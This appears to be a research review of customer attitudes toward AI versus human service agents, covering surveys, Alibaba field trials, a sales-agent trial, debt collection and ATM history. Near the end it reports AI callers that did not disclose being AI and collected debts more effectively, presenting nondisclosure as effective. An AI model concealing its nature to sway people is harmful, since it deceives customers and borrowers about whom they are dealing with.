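Travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Learning, household management and personal finance came next. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work all scored between 1.93 and 1.96, and mental health and emotional support scored much lower, at 1.51. Even for travel, the average answer was only a little above "a moderate amount".

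| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted none of it automated | Wanted all of it automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

In personal finance, about as many people wanted the AI to do everything as wanted it to do nothing. A bank that designed its service for the average customer would therefore disappoint both groups, so offering a choice becomes more attractive.

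The question asked people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, but their answers were still strongly related to how much they trusted it. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation. Trust in the AI averaged 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. If trust works the same way in every area, that difference accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.9-point gap in automation between the two. Trust covers more than competence, but doubts about performance probably explain some of the reluctance to use AI for emotional support.

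People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Two-thirds asked for help or advice, just under half asked the AI to carry out the task, and a quarter wanted both. For scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the AI to act for them, while for support in emotional distress 92% wanted something more like a partner. The researchers emphasise people's wish to keep the final decision, but only 9% of the answers mentioned a final decision, though others may have taken it for granted.

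The respondents were probably keener on AI than most customers, since 62% had a positive attitude towards it. Customers may also be warier of a company's bot than these scores suggest, because it works for the company and replaces an employee, whereas an AI agent works for its user and often replaces the user's own effort.

### Judgement and medical care

An older explanation for such differences is that people distrust machines with tasks that have no right answer. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people relied less on algorithms for tasks they saw as subjective than for those they saw as objective. The low score for creative work in 2026 fits this explanation. Communication fits it less well. It involves a good deal of taste, yet 25% of people wanted the AI to do all of it, the highest share in any area.

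People have watched language models write emails and translate text for several years, and this may have changed which tasks they think machines should do. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more of it automated. The difference is small, and it may arise partly because people who like automation are more likely to have tried it.

In another 2019 study, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. In one experiment, 40% of students signed up for a free stress assessment by a doctor, but only 26% signed up when a computer was to do it, although they were told that both were equally accurate. Average accuracy doesn't address this fear, because a patient who thinks her case is unusual can still expect the computer to get it wrong.

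In the 2026 survey, physical health scored 1.95, about the same as workplace tasks and 0.45 points below travel. Only 10% wanted the AI to take over a health task entirely. People who use AI are therefore still reluctant to automate health tasks, though no more than office work. The survey did not compare a doctor with an equally accurate machine, so it can't show whether the old gap has narrowed.

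Patients who fear being overlooked are worried about their results. A machine that asks about a patient's history and visibly uses the answers might ease that fear more than one with slightly better average results. Surveys the same researchers review also found that people accept medical AI more readily when it assists a professional than when it replaces one.

### After the company has made a mistake

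Customers who contact a company about a mistake want it fixed, but they may also want someone to be sorry. *The Feeling Skills Gap* tests whether a voice agent can meet both needs. In the first of three experiments, 130 Portuguese adults read about a household appliance that arrived with deep scratches. An agent called Mario apologised, explained what had gone wrong, sent a replacement within two hours and added a gift card. Some participants read that Mario was human and others that he was an AI.

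Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.39 out of 7 with the human Mario and 5.87 with the AI. Their intended loyalty to the company was also lower after dealing with the AI (5.42 against 6.16). In the second experiment, 132 Americans also heard a recording of Mario's lines. They were again less satisfied with the AI, by about half a point on a nine-point scale, but about equally willing to recommend the company.

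Both versions of Mario solved the problem equally fast, so neither the outcome nor the speed can explain the difference. Participants thought the AI was less empathetic, and this accounted for most or all of the lower ratings in the researchers' analysis. Still, 5.87 out of 7 is a good score for handling a complaint, and many companies would accept a loss of half a point to cut costs. But the participants were only imagining the scratches, and someone whose wedding photographs have gone missing may care more about who apologises.

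The third experiment gave 308 people a scenario about a damaged tablet, in which the service agent, Mario, showed either social or technical skills. When he showed social skills, participants rated the company as more attentive to customers' needs if he was human (6.41) than if he was an AI (5.94). When he showed technical skills, the ratings were about the same (6.08 for the human and 6.18 for the AI). A company may lose little by letting a bot diagnose the fault and arrange the replacement. A complaint can involve both kinds of work, and a human agent could take over when the customer wants to be heard.

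Companies can also try to make the bot friendlier. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, tested this by adding small talk to conversations between an AI representative and a shopper. Small talk lowered satisfaction from 5.79 to 4.91 out of 7 in the first of their four experiments, and from 5.90 to 5.27 in the second, which was set in an online shop. Participants had not expected a machine to chat, and they found it awkward.

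The third experiment tested whether people would act on this reaction. Participants earned ten points that they believed were worth money, and could give some of them to the AI, supposedly to influence its development. On average, they gave 5.40 points to the chatty version and 6.03 to the other.

Small talk did less harm when it concerned the purchase. A bot selling coffee machines might ask what kind of coffee the customer likes instead of mentioning the flu season. In the fourth experiment, satisfaction was 4.92 with relevant small talk and 3.69 with irrelevant small talk. That experiment didn't include a bot without small talk, but such bots scored well above 4.92 in the earlier experiments. Dharmaputri and colleagues compared bots only with other bots, so their results don't show how much people would enjoy the same chat with a shop assistant. The results do suggest that friendly chat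 is a poor way to make up for a bot's lack of empathy.

### Where people would rather not face a person

Customers can also find a machine's lack of human feelings a relief. Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2015) studied Sweden's state alcohol shops as they replaced counter service with self-service. Sales shifted towards drinks with hard-to-pronounce names, which customers had presumably avoided asking for. The same researchers found that people who ordered pizza online chose more complicated pizzas with more calories. Holthöwer and van Doorn later found that customers felt less judged by a service robot than by an employee when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted infection.

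Customers liked open shelves and online order forms, which have no intelligence, because they could choose without anyone listening. This preference therefore doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. It might even weaken as bots become more human-like, if customers start to feel that the bot has an opinion of them.

Embarrassment doesn't always lead people to prefer machines. Emotional support had the lowest score in the 2026 survey, even though many people find it hard to discuss their mental health. Someone may prefer to buy medicine from a machine but still want to talk to a person about the diagnosis.

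Job interviews are a harder case because the person being judged also has a lot to lose. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the interview trial mentioned earlier with a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that identified itself at the start, or a choice between the two. Of the 13,079 people who made a choice, 78% picked the AI.

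The researchers think applicants may have chosen the AI mainly for convenience, because they could talk to it whenever they liked, including immediately. In support of this, 82% of remote applicants chose the AI, compared with 69% of walk-in applicants, for whom scheduling presumably mattered less. Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose it.

Applicants may also have wanted to avoid unfair treatment. In a survey after the interview, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Only 346 people in the human group answered, so the second figure is about twenty reports. Applicants found the two kinds of interview about equally stressful, so fear of a human interviewer probably wasn't the main reason for choosing the AI.

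About 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 on the analytical test). They may have felt less exposed in front of a machine, or hoped it would be easier to impress. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a later model, based on the same trial, of what happens if employers notice this pattern. In that model, an employer that takes the choice into account hires more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. Some of them might then avoid the AI even if they liked it. Customers could face the same problem if, for example, a lender noticed that borrowers in difficulty preferred its bot.

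### Who talks and who decides

Every applicant in the trial knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. People may be happy to talk to a machine but unwilling to let it decide whether they get the job.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested how much job seekers care whether a person makes the final decision. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and either the AI decided alone or a person made the final decision. The systems also varied at random in whether applicants could appeal to a human, ask for a human assessment from the start, or get a meaningful explanation, and in whether an independent body checked the system for bias.

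Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a person made the final decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect, at 28.5 points. A right of appeal added 16 points, an explanation and a human assessment from the start each added 13, and a bias check added 7.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. People valued an appeal about as much when the machine's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%, and they did not value human involvement more as errors rose. If they wanted an appeal only to correct the machine's mistakes, they should have valued it more when the machine made more of them.

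This is good evidence that some of the demand for people would survive better machines, but it has limits. The most accurate system still rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so respondents never compared a person with a machine that was always right. They may also have expected a human to notice something special about their own application, which is again a belief about results. And their choices were hypothetical, whereas the applicants in the Philippines wanted a real job.

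Giving people the human involvement they want may take little human work. Job seekers preferred a system in which AI made suggestions about applicants and a person decided, but only by 3 points over one in which AI screened everyone first and a person chose among those who passed. The screening system keeps about nine-tenths of the appeal that human involvement adds. If the AI passes 20 of every 100 applicants, people have to assess 20 applications instead of 100.

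An employer could also add people at the end of the process. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), two studies by Zhou and colleagues found that applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejections. A company whose bot handles refund requests could similarly have staff review only the ones it refuses.

### Rules and suspicion of motives

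Customers sometimes prefer an AI to a person for making sure a company follows its own ethical rules, for example in its factories. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, compared an AI with a human executive in this job. In the first of five experiments, 259 people were more willing to buy shoes from the company when the AI had the job (4.88 out of 7, against 4.53 for the executive). An experiment with 396 students found the same for milk and T-shirts.

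The gap was largest for a bank, at 5.24 against 4.21. Participants also suspected the human of ulterior motives more than they suspected the AI, and the researchers attribute the difference to this. That is plausible, since participants had read that the bank paid its executives according to profit. A further experiment gave the explanation less support. On that explanation, the AI should have lost its advantage when participants learned that the AI or the executive had previously put money before ethics, but the advantage stayed about the same.

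In the last experiment, the researchers asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale where 100 meant the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People were about evenly split over rule enforcement and favoured the human for moral judgement. They seem to like an AI compliance officer when they read about one on its own, but not to clearly prefer one to a person when they compare the two.

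These experiments concerned rules that companies apply to themselves, and customers may feel differently about rules that a company applies to them. A passenger with a slightly overweight bag might welcome a machine that treats everyone alike, but she might also hope for a person who will make an exception. A refund bot follows rules that the company wrote in its own interest, so customers can suspect the company even if they think the bot has no motives, and the experiments with discounts showed that they often do.

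### Riding without a driver

Driverless taxis let researchers compare prices for a machine and a person doing almost the same job. The price comparison company Obi compared fares in San Francisco in March and April 2025. An average ride in one of Waymo's driverless taxis cost about $20.40, compared with $15.60 for Uber and $14.40 for Lyft, so Waymo riders were paying 31% to 41% more for a car without a driver.

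With a 20% tip, an Uber ride would have cost about $18.70, which reduces the premium to $1.70. Waymo's cars were also newer than many of its rivals' and still a novelty. It had few of them, so it could charge a price that only the most eager passengers would pay. The fares show that enough people preferred the driverless car, or at least didn't mind it, to fill a small fleet, but not what the average passenger would pay. Fares may have changed since.

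Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of driverless vehicles partly to people's unease about letting cars make life-and-death decisions. The San Francisco passengers either didn't share this unease or cared more about the ride. Most of them probably didn't think about moral dilemmas when they ordered a taxi, any more than they would have with a human driver.

Taxi rides are also a favourable case for automation, because the driver's company is a small part of the service and some passengers would rather not have it. Passengers who need help getting from the front door into the car lose more without a driver.

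### Occupations people refuse to automate

Some people object to automation on principle, even if they never deal with the machine themselves. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate such objections from doubts about performance. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of 940 occupations. Respondents considered each occupation twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than a human at lower cost.

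The public supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. For the additional 28%, the objection was mostly about performance. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), which reproduces the study's abstract, reports that people considered 12% of occupations morally off-limits. By subtraction, the remaining 30% had no majority for automation even with the better AI, but people didn't find automating them repugnant.

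The same page lists some of the scores for moral repugnance, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Occupation | Repugnance at automating it |
|---|---|
| Filing clerks | 2.17 |
| Switchboard and answering-service operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

The score most relevant to customer service, the one for switchboard operators and answering services, is among the lowest. People were also ready to automate cashiers' work before the technology could do it. A phone company that replaces its operators with a bad bot will annoy customers, but few will think it was wrong to replace the operators.

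These percentages count occupations, not workers or spending, so a tiny profession counts as much as one with millions of members. Each person rated about ten occupations, so only about 25 people rated each one, and small differences between scores mean little. The objections also protect some workers more than others, because the occupations that people resist automating tend to be better paid and disproportionately employ White and female workers.

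SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, notes that the researchers did not ask people about automating their own jobs. Riley warns that people may become less comfortable once the replacements happen. About 94% favoured AI as an aid to workers, and that share hardly rose when they imagined a better AI. The article lists bakers among the occupations that people were ambivalent about, although few customers watch one work. Riley thinks people care how some products are made as well as what they cost.

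Moral objections vary between people as well as between jobs. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research by de Mello and colleagues on people who regard AI as morally wrong. These people tended to object to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions alike, regardless of the consequences. A one-standard-deviation increase in this attitude predicted 42% less use of AI, even where it would have benefited them. The attitude preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days, which makes it less likely that people invented a moral reason to excuse a habit of not using AI, but doesn't prove that the attitude reduced their use.

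The two studies are compatible. A company that automates its switchboard may face little public opposition overall and still have a minority of customers who will never accept the bot, however good it is. The company would have to keep some human agents or lose these customers.

### With a machine that never made mistakes

Much of the resistance to bots in everyday tasks comes from doubts about how well they perform. Low trust in AI for some tasks and patients' fear of being overlooked should weaken as machines improve, though only as fast as people notice the improvement. Customers' wish for sympathy after a failure, for a person to make important decisions, and for humans in certain caring or spiritual roles would weaken less. Some customers would still prefer a perfect machine to a person because it would be private and available at any hour.

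In a hypothetical example, a company gets 100 requests, of which 70 are routine, 20 are disputes and 10 come from distressed customers. Its bot could settle all of them, but customers can choose a person instead. If 80% choose the bot for routine requests, 40% for disputes and 20% when they are distressed, human agents handle 34 requests. Disputes and distressed customers account for 20 of those 34, compared with 30 of the original 100. The remaining jobs are fewer and harder, and would probably need people with different skills.

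The number of requests that human agents handle depends mostly on the routine ones. If the share of customers choosing the bot for routine requests rose from 80% to 95%, agents would handle about 24 requests instead of 34. If the company instead persuaded every distressed customer to use the bot, agents would handle 26. Customers also have the weakest reasons to want a person for routine tasks, so the preferences that would remain even if the bot worked perfectly would keep only a small part of this company's work with human agents.

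| Condition | Pushes customers towards | Would a machine that never made mistakes change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task with a clear right answer | The machine | It would strengthen the preference |
| High stakes | A person, especially to make the final decision | Partly, but people also value the human decision itself |
| Strong emotion, such as distress after a failure | A person | Only a little, since the gap remained when the AI solved the problem |
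| Embarrassment | The machine | No, because customers want to avoid a human listener |
| Fear of unfair treatment | The machine, though the evidence is thin | Probably not, unless people suspect the company behind it |
| Need for discretion or an exception to the rules | A person | Partly, if customers believe the machine can weigh their case |
| Consistent enforcement of agreed rules | Neither clearly | Probably little, since the doubts are about motives |
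| Caring or spiritual role | A person | No, for most of those who object on principle |

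## Field trials that put bots in place of human agents

Much of the evidence on which tasks people leave to machines comes from surveys and imagined situations. Some companies have instead tested bots against human agents on real customers, who usually did not know about the comparison. These trials can show whether replacing people with bots lowers sales, ratings or repayments.

### Alibaba's AI agent

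In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI customer service agent on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 service workers. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI agent alongside their usual chats, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves.

The AI agent took only standard requests, mostly about payments, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It followed the same written procedures as the workers. A supervising worker could watch each of its chats and take over at any time. Monitoring software also called the worker in when a request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer's messages showed frustration. The worker continued in the same chat, so customers did not have to queue again. Customers had not chosen the channel, so gatekeeper aversion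 could not keep them away from the bot.

These standard chats were about 15% shorter than when people handled them. The share that led to a repeat contact (the same customer returning with the same problem within seven days) rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise could be chance, although it just reached statistical significance when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. Across all chats, 43% led to a repeat contact. Ratings for the standard chats fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale, a large drop given that the average across all chats was 3.57.

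For each chat the AI agent had started, the researchers then found a similar one that a worker had handled throughout. Both chats in a pair involved the same kind of problem, similar customers and a similar tone in the first message. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their matches.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
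| The AI agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Software called a worker because the request was too hard | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

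The changes in length are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper reports those estimates directly as percentages, so its figure for the chats that the AI agent finished alone is 64.6% instead of 48%.

Those chats are the best evidence that customers are less satisfied with a bot even when it seems to solve their problems as well. They took about half as long, and customers came back no more often, yet ratings were 0.86 points lower. These chats account for roughly two-thirds of the total loss in ratings. The researchers attribute the loss to how the AI agent communicated. A newer model might communicate better, but customers may also have disliked getting their answer from a machine, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure of whether the problem was solved, because a customer who gives up doesn't come back.

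### Why workers could rescue some chats and not others

When a request was too hard for the AI agent, a worker took over. This added time, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start. Customers who had become frustrated gave much lower ratings and came back more often, even after a person took over.

One reason is that the software usually noticed the frustration late in the chat, after several unhelpful exchanges. Workers also made less effort in these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and asked fewer useful questions. Wang and colleagues rated 44% of these conversations as proactive on the worker's part, compared with 57% after a technical failure. However, the workers showed just as much empathy. The researchers compare their behaviour to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they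 expect to fail.

Pay may have mattered too. Workers seem to have been paid for standard chats only by the number they handled, while their pay for other chats included a quality bonus. They would then have had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down in a standard chat.

The table probably makes these rescues look worse than they were. The software picked out customers who had already lost patience, while the matched chats had only started similarly, and most never went badly. The same selection favours the AI agent in the chats it finished alone, since none had gone badly enough for anyone to step in, which makes their low ratings more striking.

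Workers who stepped in without waiting for the software did better with their customers, which suggests that stepping in earlier helps. But even if workers had fully satisfied every customer in the frustrated group, the overall loss in ratings would have shrunk by less than a fifth, because that group was small.

### The chats left to people

The trial also improved the chats that the AI agent took no part in. Their ratings rose by 0.09 points, and they became 1.8% shorter. Workers with an AI agent switched away from these chats less often and spent six fewer seconds per chat attending to other customers.

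These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain outweighed the large loss. The average rating across all chats rose by 0.055 points, though this could be due to chance. If both effects stayed the same size, the AI agent would lower the average once it took more than about 18% of chats. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because an agent that took more chats would also free up more of the workers' attention.

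Alibaba developed this agent in May 2024. A current one would probably need a human to step in much less often, but it would not necessarily earn better ratings in the chats the 2024 agent could already finish alone. Despite the ratings, Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

### When the AI advises and a person replies

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested AI as an assistant to human agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience. About half of them got an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send the suggested text, edit it or ignore it. Customers saw only the human agent's messages.

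Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and chat length by 1.1%. It raised ratings by 0.04 points and lowered the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points. Repeat contacts within three days did not change. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The researchers estimate that, among agents who took up the assistant, using it in every chat instead of none would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

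The two trials took place on the same platform in the same year, but ratings rose slightly when a person passed on the AI's suggestions and fell sharply when the AI spoke to the customer itself. The trials covered different kinds of chat and different software, so the difference in ratings doesn't measure how much customers value dealing with a person. Repeat contacts changed little in either trial, perhaps because Alibaba's written procedures determined what a customer could get, whoever was answering.

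The effects also varied between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, but fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The best agents spent longer on other chats and answered more slowly when they used the assistant.

The estimated gain of 0.81 for the lowest-rated agents is probably exaggerated. Agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better the next, with or without help. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant went from 2.18 to 2.98, so the estimate implies that similar agents without it did not improve at all.

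Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found similar benefits in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, a year-long experiment covering 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The company gave its agents AI reply suggestions at different, randomly chosen dates. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the AI replied 22% faster, sent more messages and wrote with more empathy. The AI helped new agents most, and customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive. Customers who repeatedly complained about problems such as late deliveries did not become more positive, because better messages could not fix those problems.

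After a chatbot had failed them, customers who got very quick replies from a human agent suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. These customers were getting prompt answers from a person, so neither a poor result nor a slow process explains their reaction. They were reacting to their suspicion about who was answering, although the chatbot's failure had given them good reason to be wary.

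### Selling on 100 websites

The most recent trial produced the result most favourable to bots. Tannenbaum, whose company sells the AI sales agent being tested, ran the trial on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Many of the sites came from his network of clients and agencies.

The trial compared the AI agent with human staff on the 20 sites that already had staffed live chat, including hotels, holiday rentals and furniture shops. Their 59 employees kept their usual scripts and hours. The trial randomly showed visitors either the employees' chat window or that of the AI agent, which introduced itself as an AI. Of the shoppers who chatted with the AI agent, 11.26% bought or booked something or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff.

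The margin of error for the AI agent's sales runs from 5% below the staff's to 6% above. Customers were also about equally satisfied, at 4.42 out of five for the AI agent and 4.43 for the staff.

Each conversation cost $0.06 with the AI agent and $3.40 with an employee. The $0.06 covers computing and monitoring but not development. With the AI agent, a site with 10,000 chats a year would save about $33,400, and about six more shoppers would buy if the small difference in sales were real. The saving of $3.34 per chat would outweigh any lost business unless the AI agent drove away more than one customer worth $300 in every 90 chats.

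However, the percentages cover only shoppers who sent at least one message, so they leave out visitors who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and closed the window. The truck drivers' penalty for disclosure consisted largely of such refusals. The staff's chat window and the AI agent's looked different from the start, so they may also have attracted different people. Tannenbaum planned to compare everyone who was shown each window, which would have avoided this problem, but the results he gives for that comparison cover only those who chatted. Some customers may also have finished their purchase with an employee, because the AI agent could pass them to a person on request.

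The trial also helps separate the effect of selling quality from the effect of the AI label. On all 100 sites, some visitors got a second AI agent, which ran on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 and had the same chat window, product data and AI label as Tannenbaum's agent. Tannenbaum's agent, which he had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, sold to 21.6% more of the people who chatted with it. If that gap was the same on the 20 staffed sites, the general-purpose agent would have sold to about 9.3% of shoppers there, a much smaller share than the human staff did.

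Both agents carried the label, so it can't explain that gap. The trained agent asked what the customer needed before recommending something in 82% of its conversations, compared with 81% for the staff and 61% for the general-purpose agent. Among shoppers willing to chat with a machine, how well the agent sold seems to have mattered a good deal more than its being a machine.

These shoppers were also in an easy situation. They were choosing a sofa or a hotel room and had not yet been let down, whereas the Taobao customers had a problem they wanted solved.

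### A voice system in place of a phone menu

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecom company that replaced its phone menu with a voice system that understood speech. The study compares two automated systems, but it shows how customers adapt to a new one. At first, callers spent longer with the new system and asked for human agents more often, but both effects were temporary. Complaints also fell, and that decrease lasted.

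A company that had stopped the trial early would have concluded that the new system increased the need for staff. With complex requests, callers seem to have learned from earlier calls how to use the system, and complaints then fell. But experience did not make callers more tolerant when the system failed to recognise what they said, and these failures led to more complaints and more requests for a person.

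### Asking people to repay a debt

In the loan calls described earlier, an undisclosed bot offered people more credit and sold as well as good human callers. Choi and colleagues studied the use of bots to collect debts owed to a Chinese consumer lender.

The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to an AI caller for the first four days of calls and others to human callers from the start. From the sixth day after the payment was due, people made all the calls. After the first day of calls, the AI had brought in 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. By the fifth day after the due date, the gap was 12 points. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 by the thirtieth, and a year later it was 0.7.

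Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds than on a human caller, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. Those who did promise were 20 points less likely to pay the same day than people who had promised a human caller. The human callers phoned more often, but this explains only part of the gap.

Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next monthly payment and 1.3 points for the twelfth. To see whether any weak start has this effect, the researchers looked at borrowers first called at a weekend or by an inexperienced employee. These borrowers also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. This suggests that contact with a machine did some of the harm, although even the inexperienced employees collected more than the AI.

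This AI caller followed a script and had a synthetic voice that people easily recognised as not human. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, so a current voice agent might do much better. After allowing for employees' salaries, the AI was about as cost-effective as human callers for small debts and less so for larger ones.

Two other randomised trials in loan collection had very different results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents that did not disclose that they were AI collected 49% to 94% more than human employees when they showed a suitable emotion. They were friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When the emotions were reversed, the AI did worse than people because it followed the unsuitable instructions more faithfully.

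An AI can therefore be very good at collecting debts if borrowers don't know they are dealing with one. Neither study compared the same AI with and without disclosure, so it is unclear how much of the lender's loss came from borrowers recognising the AI.

### Which outcomes suffer

Ratings give the clearest evidence that customers prefer human agents, but only in the Alibaba trial, where customers rated the bot lower even though it was faster and apparently solved their problems as often. Shoppers in the 2026 trial rated the AI agent as highly as the staff. They had chosen to chat with a labelled AI, and it was newer and better than Alibaba's, so the two results don't conflict.

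Using bots led to little or no increase in repeat contacts. The only clear increase was among customers who were already frustrated when a person took over, and some of it reflects the kind of customers they were.

Sales fell little or not at all when shoppers had chosen to chat. The large drops came in unsolicited calls when the caller disclosed that it was a bot or had an obviously synthetic voice. A company that uses a bot to answer its customers therefore risks losing fewer sales than one that uses it to phone them.

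These trials are worst at measuring customer loyalty, which matters most for the decision to automate. Only the debt-collection trial followed people for a year, and it found a small loss that persisted. But borrowers can't take their business elsewhere, so the loss took the form of missed payments.

Trials that last only weeks cannot measure how many customers leave later. The Alibaba trial ran for 17 days, so the average chat took place about eight days before the end. The AI agent handled about 11,500 chats. If it eventually drove away one customer for every 200 chats, Alibaba would lose about 58 customers. That rate is close to the level at which, in the earlier example, letting customers choose becomes better than forcing them to use the bot. If those customers left at an even pace over the year after their chats, only one or two would have gone by the end of the trial.

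Alibaba also assigned the AI agent to workers rather than to customers, so a customer who came back with another question might get the AI agent one week and a person the next. The lender kept each borrower in the same group, which allowed later missed payments to be traced to the first few calls. To measure how many customers a bot drives away, a company would also have to keep each customer in the same group and wait to see who leaves.

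## How fast customers took to earlier self-service machines

Most field trials of bots end before customers have had time to get used to them. People have used cash machines and self-service petrol pumps for decades, so the history of these machines gives a better idea of how long acceptance takes. This history also helps separate the effects of customers' tastes from those of cost, law and technical limits.

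### Cash machines

Barclays installed the first cash machines in a London suburb in 1967, according to Sweet (2017) in *The ATM at 50*. They paid out only a fixed sum in exchange for a special voucher, and bank employees added up the transactions by hand at the end of each day. Early machines also tended to swallow cards and pay out the wrong amount, as Oks (2026) writes in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Customers who avoided them may simply have been put off by these errors.

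In 1977, Citibank began installing better cash machines in its New York branches, a move the New York Times called a $50 million gamble. Customers could get cash at any hour, and the machine took about 30 seconds where a teller took a few minutes, but most customers at a branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller. When a blizzard closed the city's banks for days the following January, use of cash machines rose by only 20%, according to the History Channel's *Automated Teller Machines*. But the snow also kept people at home, so the small rise is weak evidence of what they preferred.

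The historian Bernardo Bátiz-Lazo told Sweet that early users of cash machines often checked their balance before withdrawing money and again afterwards, to see whether the machine had recorded the withdrawal. They worried that it hadn't, but by using the machine they found out that it worked. Citibank's 468 machines later handled about 30% of its consumer business, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*.

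The rest of the country took much longer. *Changes in the Use of Electronic Means of Payment* (Bednar and Mester, 2015) reports figures from a US household survey that the Federal Reserve repeats every three years.

| Share of US households | 1995 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a cash-machine card | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| Have a card, head of household over 60 | 44.2% | 77.7% |
| Have a card, low income | 38.5% | 74.7% |
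| Deal with a bank or other financial firm mainly in person | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Deal with one mainly by computer | 3.7% | 65.4% |

Households could name more than one main way of dealing with their banks, so the last two rows overlap. Nearly thirty years after the first machines, more than a third of households had no card, and most households headed by someone over 60 had none. Some households without a card had no bank account, so reluctance doesn't explain the whole figure. The gap in card ownership between households headed by someone under 30 and those headed by someone over 60 narrowed from 28 percentage points in 1995 to 15 in 2013.

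Customers kept using tellers after they adopted the machines. The share who named branch visits as a main way of banking barely changed in 18 years, though customers may have visited less often. A high adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how much work a machine has taken from staff.

### What happened to the tellers

The economist James Bessen made cash machines the standard example of automation that doesn't destroy jobs. In *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), he reports that the average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other products.

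These two figures don't quite cancel out. A bank with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers would have ended up with 143 branches and 1,859 tellers, or 7% fewer tellers. It would have needed 154 branches to keep all 2,000. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts teller jobs at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010, so most of that growth must have had other causes. Banks opened the new branches partly because deregulation allowed them to.

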